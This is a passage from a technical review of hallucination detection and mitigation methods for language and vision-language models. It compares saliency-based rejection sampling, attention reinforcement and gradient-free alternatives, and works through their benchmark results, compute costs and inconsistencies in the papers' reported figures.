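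Attention and gradients have a more limited role in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. The paper's detector divides a question into two-word spans and replaces the embeddings of one span at a time with the model's average embedding. It records how each replacement changes the model's preference between its answer and an alternative. It then deletes the most influential span and repeats the procedure. A logistic regression uses the results and some of the model's hidden vectors to predict whether the answer is correct.

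Testing every span is slow, so the researchers used either attention or gradients to choose which spans to test. The attention version divides the question into twelve blocks and keeps the six with the highest scores. The gradient version measures how sensitive the two answers are to neutralising each token and keeps the sentences with the most influence, so it takes gradients with respect to the input, not the attention weights. For the Llama AUROCs given earlier, the researchers trained the detector on questions about scientists and applied it unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

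| Model | All spans | Spans chosen by attention | Spans chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.850 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.761 | 0.811 |

Gradients did better than attention for all three models, but only the difference for Qwen was large. The advantage disappeared when training and test questions came from the same dataset. In those tests, across three models and four datasets, attention had the higher AUROC seven times and gradients four times, with one tie. The two never differed by more than 0.018.

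The test is not very sensitive to the choice between the two signals. Of the logistic regression's 127 inputs, 64 describe hidden vectors of the original question and answer, so they are the same whichever spans the program tests. Also, one version selects blocks of text and the other selects sentences, so the higher result for Qwen may come from keeping whole sentences rather than from the gradient.

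None of these studies uses the attention–gradient product to detect errors in a text-only model. Huang and Chan used an equivalent formula only to find influential words in the input, and *AURORA* uses gradients of the model's parameters. A direct test could reuse the data and code from Vazhentsev and colleagues or Binkowski and colleagues, replacing the attention weight in each selected head with the product.

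### Wrong answers that depend strongly on the prompt

*When the Wrong Key Wins* also tested whether wrong answers depend less on the words in the question. One example asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. The model chooses Clapton, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

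The researchers measured such associations in questions about scientists, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned the relevant facts. Neutralising a keyword, such as an award or a university, changed the gap in per-token log-probability between the two candidates by an average of 0.453 when the original answer was wrong and 0.500 when it was right. Neutralising unrelated spans of the same length had almost no effect on average. Wrong answers therefore depended on the keywords nearly as strongly as right ones.

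The direction of a keyword's influence mattered more. When the answer was wrong, 19.3 per cent of keyword pairs pulled strongly towards different candidates, compared with 13.7 per cent when it was right. In a separate test, the model repeatedly retried 91 questions it had answered wrongly and gave the right answer in 37.9 per cent of attempts. Neutralising the keyword that favoured the wrong candidate raised this to 52.4 per cent, while neutralising the one that favoured the right candidate lowered it to 15.4 per cent.

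LVLMs-Saliency takes absolute values, so it would treat these two keywords alike. A version that kept the sign would be more likely to detect the conflict, but it would not reveal which keyword was misleading, because a sound reason and a false association can both strongly support the chosen answer. The experiment also measured dependence on the prompt, while the saliency hypothesis concerns dependence on previous output. The experiment shows that low dependence on context is not a general sign of hallucination in text-only models, but a narrower effect could still exist in captions.

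No signal worked best on every task. On the questions about scientists whose facts Llama knew, the full removal method had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.730 for a detector trained on hidden vectors. On grade-school mathematics, the hidden-vector detector did better, with 0.806 against 0.747 for removal. *When the Wrong Key Wins* suggests that mathematical errors often arise over several steps, so removing one phrase reveals less about them.

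### Access and cost

All these methods need the model's internal values or token probabilities, which companies that offer a model only through a chat interface usually don't provide. The table compares what each method needs.

| Method | Main input | Computation | Labelled examples | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaIAT* threshold | Attention to the caption so far | Normal generation | Yes, to set the threshold | Next token |
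| RAUQ | Selected attention weights and token confidence | Normal generation | No training; one setting chosen on a small sample | Whole answer |
| SinkProbe | Full attention maps | One forward pass | Yes | Whole answer |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins* | Effects of removing words, plus hidden vectors | Many forward passes | Yes | Whole answer |
| LVLMs-Saliency | Attention weights and their gradients | One backward pass per token | Only to set a threshold | Each token |

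RAUQ added 0.3 per cent to the running time of Llama-3.1-8B, raising the average from 1.16 to 1.17 seconds per answer. Detectors that generate several answers and compare them took 6 to 11 seconds. SinkProbe's logistic regression is also fast, but the program must either store the full attention maps or use a special kernel that computes the sink scores without storing the maps.

How much computation the attention–gradient product takes depends on its normalisation. LVLMs-Saliency divides by the norm of each layer's full table, so the backward pass must cover every position. With the parameters frozen, a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass over the same positions. For a 100-token caption after 650 tokens of image and text, 100 backward passes would cover about 70,000 positions. Generating the caption with a cache covers about 750 positions, so scoring every token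 would multiply the arithmetic by more than ninety.

A version without the full-table norm could take much less computation. The attention weights in the predicting row affect the next-token scores only through the vector at that same position, because no earlier position can read from it. The program can compute the exact gradients for this row by going back through that one position and leaving the cached keys and values unchanged. That adds about 100 positions to the 750 already needed, or about 13 per cent more arithmetic. Dividing by the norm of the single row instead would still remove the shared factor of 1 − p. The same run would also provide the attention weights, so a researcher could compare the product with attention alone on the same tokens with almost no extra computation.

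## Can saliency scores reduce hallucinations during generation?

Zhang and colleagues used their saliency score to reject weakly connected words before the model writes them. Combined with LocoRE, their technique for strengthening attention to recent words, this filter cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions that mentioned an object absent from the image from 48.0 to 35.6 per cent. But LocoRE, which does not compute saliency, achieved most of this reduction by itself. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the filter with one that rejects words by a simpler criterion, so the better captions are weak evidence that saliency identifies hallucinated tokens.

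### Rejecting words with low saliency

Zhang and colleagues call the filter Saliency-Guided Rejection Sampling (SGRS). It repeats these steps for every new token:

1. The model computes its probabilities, and the program keeps the K most likely tokens as candidates.
2. The program draws one candidate and computes its saliency score, averaged over the previous output tokens.
3. It averages the scores of the most recent tokens in the text and multiplies the result by a fraction α. This gives the cut-off.
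4. If the candidate's score reaches the cut-off, the program adds the candidate to the text. Otherwise it discards the candidate and draws another, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If no candidate passes, the program takes the one with the highest saliency.

In the main experiments, α is 0.6. If the recent tokens average 0.50, the cut-off is 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, so "blue" with a score of 0.22 fails and "white" with 0.41 passes. If all three candidates fail, with scores of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.25, the program picks the one with 0.28, even if the model gives it the lowest probability.

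A relative cut-off adapts to models such as Qwen2-VL, whose scores are higher overall. It also removes much of the length effect, except at the start of a caption, because neighbouring tokens have almost the same number of words before them. Suppose the score averages over output words only, and the previous words always have a combined saliency of 0.8. The second to fifth words then score 0.80, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.20, which makes the cut-off for the sixth word 0.25. The sixth word scores 0.16 and fails, although it depends on the preceding text as much as the earlier words did. By the sixtieth word, the same calculation causes no rejections.

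The cut-off also falls as the scores fall. If the last ten tokens all scored 0.50 and each new token only just passes, the cut-off drops from 0.30 to 0.14 after ten more tokens. The filter is therefore least able to stop a gradual decline, yet Zhang and colleagues argue that hallucinations emerge gradually as saliency decays.

The normalisation causes a different problem, because a word's saliency on the text falls when its saliency on the image rises. Suppose the photograph for the earlier caption, "a table with plates, knives and", shows flowers but no forks. "Forks" might score 0.45, and "flowers", which depends on the image, 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.30, SGRS would reject the true word and accept the false one. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the filter rejects correct words.

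### Strengthening attention to recent words

LocoRE, short for Local Coherence Reinforcement, acts after the program has accepted a token. When the model computes the next one, LocoRE multiplies its attention weights on recent output tokens by

γ = 1 + β

and leaves the other weights alone. With β = 0.15, the value for LLaVA-1.5, each affected weight rises by 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call the gain "distance-aware", but every token inside the window gets the same gain and every token outside it gets none.

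Suppose a head gives the image and prompt a total weight of 0.60, recent words 0.30 and older words 0.10. LocoRE raises the 0.30 by 15 per cent to 0.345, so the weights add up to 1.045, and the formulas don't rescale them to total 1. The text also describes the modified weights as going into the softmax, which would be a different operation. Multiplying a raw score by 1.15 raises its exponential by 35 per cent if the score is 2, but lowers it by 26 per cent if the score is −2, so LocoRE would weaken attention to some of the recent words it is meant to emphasize.

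The formulas also exclude the last generated token, because they define P as its position and apply the gain only to positions before P. Yet the statistical comparison of correct and hallucinated tokens used the saliency of that last token. This may be an indexing error in the formulas that isn't in the code.

LocoRE applies the same gain whether the next word has high or low saliency. *AdaIAT* found that the model attends less to its own caption when it hallucinates an object, and this would justify LocoRE just as well without any gradients. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the wrong word "clock" without LocoRE and the correct word "watch" with it, and the saliency of the recent words was higher with LocoRE. Part of that increase is automatic, because raising an attention weight also raises the saliency score unless the gradient falls.

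### Results on captions and yes/no questions

The table shows the ablation, which tests each technique alone and both together. Lower is better for CHAIR, and higher is better for POPE.

| Setting | LLaVA CHAIR-S | LLaVA CHAIR-I | LLaVA POPE F1 | Qwen2-VL CHAIR-S | Qwen2-VL CHAIR-I | Qwen2-VL POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 48.0 | 13.9 | 85.4 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 86.6 |
| LocoRE alone | 38.4 | 10.2 | 86.9 | 23.5 | 6.8 | 87.5 |
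| SGRS alone | 36.5 | 9.0 | 86.9 | 20.5 | 5.6 | 87.9 |
| Both | 35.6 | 8.2 | 87.0 | 19.3 | 5.1 | 88.0 |
| Both, with β = 1.0 | 50.2 | 20.9 | 60.3 | 37.5 | 18.5 | 55.3 |

LLaVA hallucinated less without mentioning fewer real objects. Recall was 75.2 per cent for the ordinary model and 75.4 per cent with SGRS and LocoRE together, while the average caption length fell only from 102.2 to 98.2. LocoRE alone gave the same recall and length as the two together, which is odd because SGRS changes the words the model writes.

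The results are averages over 500 samples. For two CHAIR-S values near 37 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the samples were independent, and somewhat less when both methods describe the same photographs. The fall from 48.0 to 35.6 is therefore too large to be due to chance, but LLaVA's three improved settings are too close together to rank. Since 36.5 per cent of 500 captions is 182.5, some of the figures must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of captions.

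The last row uses the strongest reinforcement Zhang and colleagues report, which doubles attention to recent words. LLaVA's POPE F1 falls to 60.3, below the 66.7 a model would get by answering "yes" to every question. The useful range for β is evidently narrow. Zhang and colleagues chose a different value for each model (0.15 and 0.20).

The paper is inconsistent about the best value of β. It gives 0.15 for the full method on LLaVA, then recommends 1.2 a few sentences later. A β of 1.2 would multiply the attention weights by 2.2, more than the setting that ruined the POPE results. The 1.2 may have been meant as the multiplier, which corresponds to a β of 0.20, the value used for Qwen2-VL.

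They also claim that the full method reduces LLaVA's CHAIR hallucination rate by 28.3 per cent, but in one table the rate falls from 48.0 to 35.6, a reduction of 25.8 per cent. Another table gives LLaVA's starting rate as 51.0, which would make the reduction 30.2 per cent. The claimed reduction of 22.8 per cent for Qwen2-VL matches its table.

Forgetting cannot easily explain the POPE results, because there is no earlier output to forget when the model generates the first word of a reply. LocoRE may have helped because its formula, like the one for the saliency score, counts LLaVA's user question as output, so it probably strengthened attention to the end of the question. SGRS alone raised POPE accuracy from 84.0 to 87.4 per cent, even though it has no recent output scores from which to calculate a cut-off for the first word. Either the program handled the first word in a way the paper doesn't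 describe, or some other part of the decoding differed from the baseline.

### Do the improvements come from saliency?

LocoRE alone produced 9.6 of the 12.4 points by which LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S fell. The share varies between models, as the table shows.

| Model | Ordinary CHAIR-S | LocoRE alone | Both | Share of the fall with LocoRE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.0 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 77% |
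| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.2 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 68% |
| InternVL-7B | 46.6 | 40.2 | 34.4 | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.2 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 46% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.0 | 23.5 | 19.3 | 26% |

For Qwen2-VL-7B, most of the improvement required the SGRS filter, so LocoRE does not make it redundant for every model. Two scores reported for a sixth model, InternVL-13B, are probably typing errors. They show the model getting worse when SGRS was added to LocoRE, with CHAIR-S rising from 43.6 to 45.2 and CHAIR-I from 12.5 to 14.0, but the gains printed beside 45.2 and 14.0 would fit scores of 42.0 and 10.0.

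Gradient-free methods from other papers also come close to the full saliency method. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, EAH, an earlier technique that strengthens selected attention heads, reached a CHAIR-S of 36.4 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. That is 0.8 points worse, a difference of four captions in 500.

Even where SGRS clearly improves captions, the improvement does not show that the rejected tokens were hallucinated, because rejecting harmless words can also change a caption. For example, if the filter rejects "also" in "there are also", the model may end the description instead of adding several more objects, some of them false. The CHAIR score would then improve even though the filter had detected no hallucinated tokens.

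The fall in CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, gives a rough check on the filter's accuracy. With SGRS alone, it fell from 13.9 to 9.0 per cent, about a third. If the bell curves fitted to LLaVA's saliency scores were accurate, a fixed cut-off of 0.30 would catch 89 per cent of hallucinated tokens. The two figures need not agree, because SGRS uses a different version of the score and a moving cut-off, and a rejected object may be replaced by another false one. Still, a very accurate detector should have removed more than a third of the false objects.

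The paper lacks a control that rejects the same number of candidates without using saliency. One version would reject candidates at random, at the same points in the caption. If it produced similar captions, resampling alone would explain the gain. Another version would reject the least probable candidates. Low probability is a sign of hallucination, so the saliency filter would need to beat this version to justify its backward pass. Both versions should use the same top-K sampling as SGRS, since one of the paper's tables labels its baseline as beam search, a method that follows several likely continuations at once.

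Logging the rejected candidates would allow a more direct test of the detector. Researchers could compare the share of rejected object words that named something absent from the image with the share among accepted ones. They could also check whether each replacement was correct. CHAIR's object list could automate these checks for nouns, but not for colours or numbers.

### Time and memory

The full method takes 30 to 40 per cent longer per token than greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. LocoRE alone adds less than 2 per cent. At α = 0.6, generation takes 30.8 milliseconds per token, so the filter accounts for roughly 7 to 9 milliseconds of that.

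The reported time is too short for the calculation as written, which needs gradients for every position. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 700 positions, the backward pass takes about 2 × 7 billion × 700, or 10 trillion, operations. An A100, the graphics processor used in the experiments, would need about 31 milliseconds at its peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. The reported time would fit the version that needs less computation because it runs the backward pass through only the predicting position.

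Raising α to 0.9 lowers LLaVA's CHAIR-S to 30.0 but slows generation to 41.2 milliseconds per token. If scoring candidates accounts for all the extra time, the program scores more than twice as many as at α = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement marginal, although at 5.6 points it is twice what SGRS adds to LocoRE at α = 0.6. They prefer 0.6 because a stricter filter is slower and may reject correct words, which can make the text less natural.

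Memory is a harder limit, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass. Zhang and colleagues could not run SGRS on models with 72 billion parameters, even on A100s with 80 gigabytes. (At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 144 gigabytes, so such a model would need several processors even without gradients.) They tested the full method only on models with up to 13 billion parameters. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, they used LocoRE alone, which lowered CHAIR-S from 43.6 to 41.8.

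### Saliency as a diagnosis instead of a filter

Two other methods for vision-language models use attention–gradient saliency or a similar score to study where the model goes wrong, but neither computes gradients while generating text. Instead, they use attention and other values from the forward pass to choose which heads and tokens to adjust.

Tang and colleagues call their method VisFlow. Their saliency analysis found little information flowing from image tokens and a great deal from the system message. VisFlow responds by changing attention at two levels:

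- For tokens, it measures how much attention each image token receives from the other image tokens. It treats those above a twentieth of the maximum as relevant, and those above half of it as sinks. For captions, it multiplies the text's attention to relevant tokens by 10 and to sinks by 0.4, then rescales each row to sum to 1.
- For heads, it finds those that attend mostly to the system message or to nearby text. It reduces the first group's attention to the system message by 60 per cent and removes the second group's attention to text in the first eight layers.

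The second adjustment is nearly the opposite of LocoRE. Tang and colleagues list too much dependence on the previous token among the causes of hallucination, while Zhang and colleagues blame too little. Both groups report improvements on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two accounts could be compatible if attention to recent words hurts in certain early heads and helps elsewhere, but LocoRE's formula doesn't distinguish those heads from the rest.

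Tang and colleagues also included a control that the SGRS experiments lack. They disabled four heads of each type and measured the effect on captions. Disabling text heads in the early layers lowered CHAIR-S from 20 to 15 per cent, while disabling random heads left it at 20, so the improvement depended on which heads were disabled. Recall fell slightly in both cases.

*Look Clearly Before Answering* presents Saliency-Driven Perceptual Realignment (SDPR). Its analysis of answers on MME, the general test of vision-language models, found that the ten tokens with the most attention received 36 per cent of it in hallucinated responses and 20 per cent in faithful ones. SDPR then makes three changes:

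- It selects the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention to the image in each of the middle layers, and finds the five patches that dominate them. It replaces each patch's weight with the average over a three-by-three square. A sink with a weight of 0.40 among neighbours at 0.01 drops to 0.05, while a patch at 0.10 among neighbours at 0.08 only drops to 0.08.
- It rescales the stored keys of the image tokens according to their similarity to the question, so that relevant patches are easier to find later.
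- It applies contrastive decoding, which computes a second set of logits biased towards what language alone would predict. When the two sets disagree, it subtracts part of the second from the first.

The "saliency" in SDPR's name refers to the maps in its first two steps, which come from attention weights and hidden vectors. The third step, contrastive decoding, accounts for most of the gain. With captions limited to 32 tokens, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 10.8 to 8.4 on its own, while the first two steps together lowered it to 10.2. All three steps lowered it to 7.2.

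The next table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5. VisFlow and SDPR have lower starting values here, largely because they limited captions to 64 tokens, so the relative reduction is the fairer comparison.

| Method | Gradients during generation | Ordinary CHAIR-S | CHAIR-S with method | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRS and LocoRE | Yes | 48.0 | 35.6 | 26% |
| LocoRE alone | No | 48.0 | 38.4 | 20% |
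| VisFlow | No | 20.0 | 15.0 | 25% |
| SDPR | No | 21.2 | 15.2 | 28% |

VisFlow also raised recall from 59.1 to 63.1 per cent, and improved F1 on the hardest POPE questions from 73.5 to 84.4. SDPR raised average POPE accuracy on the COCO photographs from 80.9 to 85.2 per cent. These results come from different prompts and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show no visible advantage for SGRS from computing gradients for every word.

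Attention can also help decide when to intervene. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALMES* that contrastive decoding at every step can spoil correct text and cause new hallucinations. They trained a small classifier on attention features from the words before an object name, and they use contrastive decoding only when the classifier estimates a high risk of hallucination. They report that this improved existing contrastive methods and did less damage to correct text.

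A study of captions for 5,000 photographs found that attention to the previous text was weaker before hallucinated nouns, and that the difference grew as the noun approached. This is closer to an early warning than the saliency comparison, which scores only the hallucinated token. However, the study's measure averages attention over all the previous words, so it falls as a caption gets longer. The study also excluded correct nouns that followed the first hallucinated one, which removed many late correct examples. Some of the difference in attention may therefore be another effect of position.
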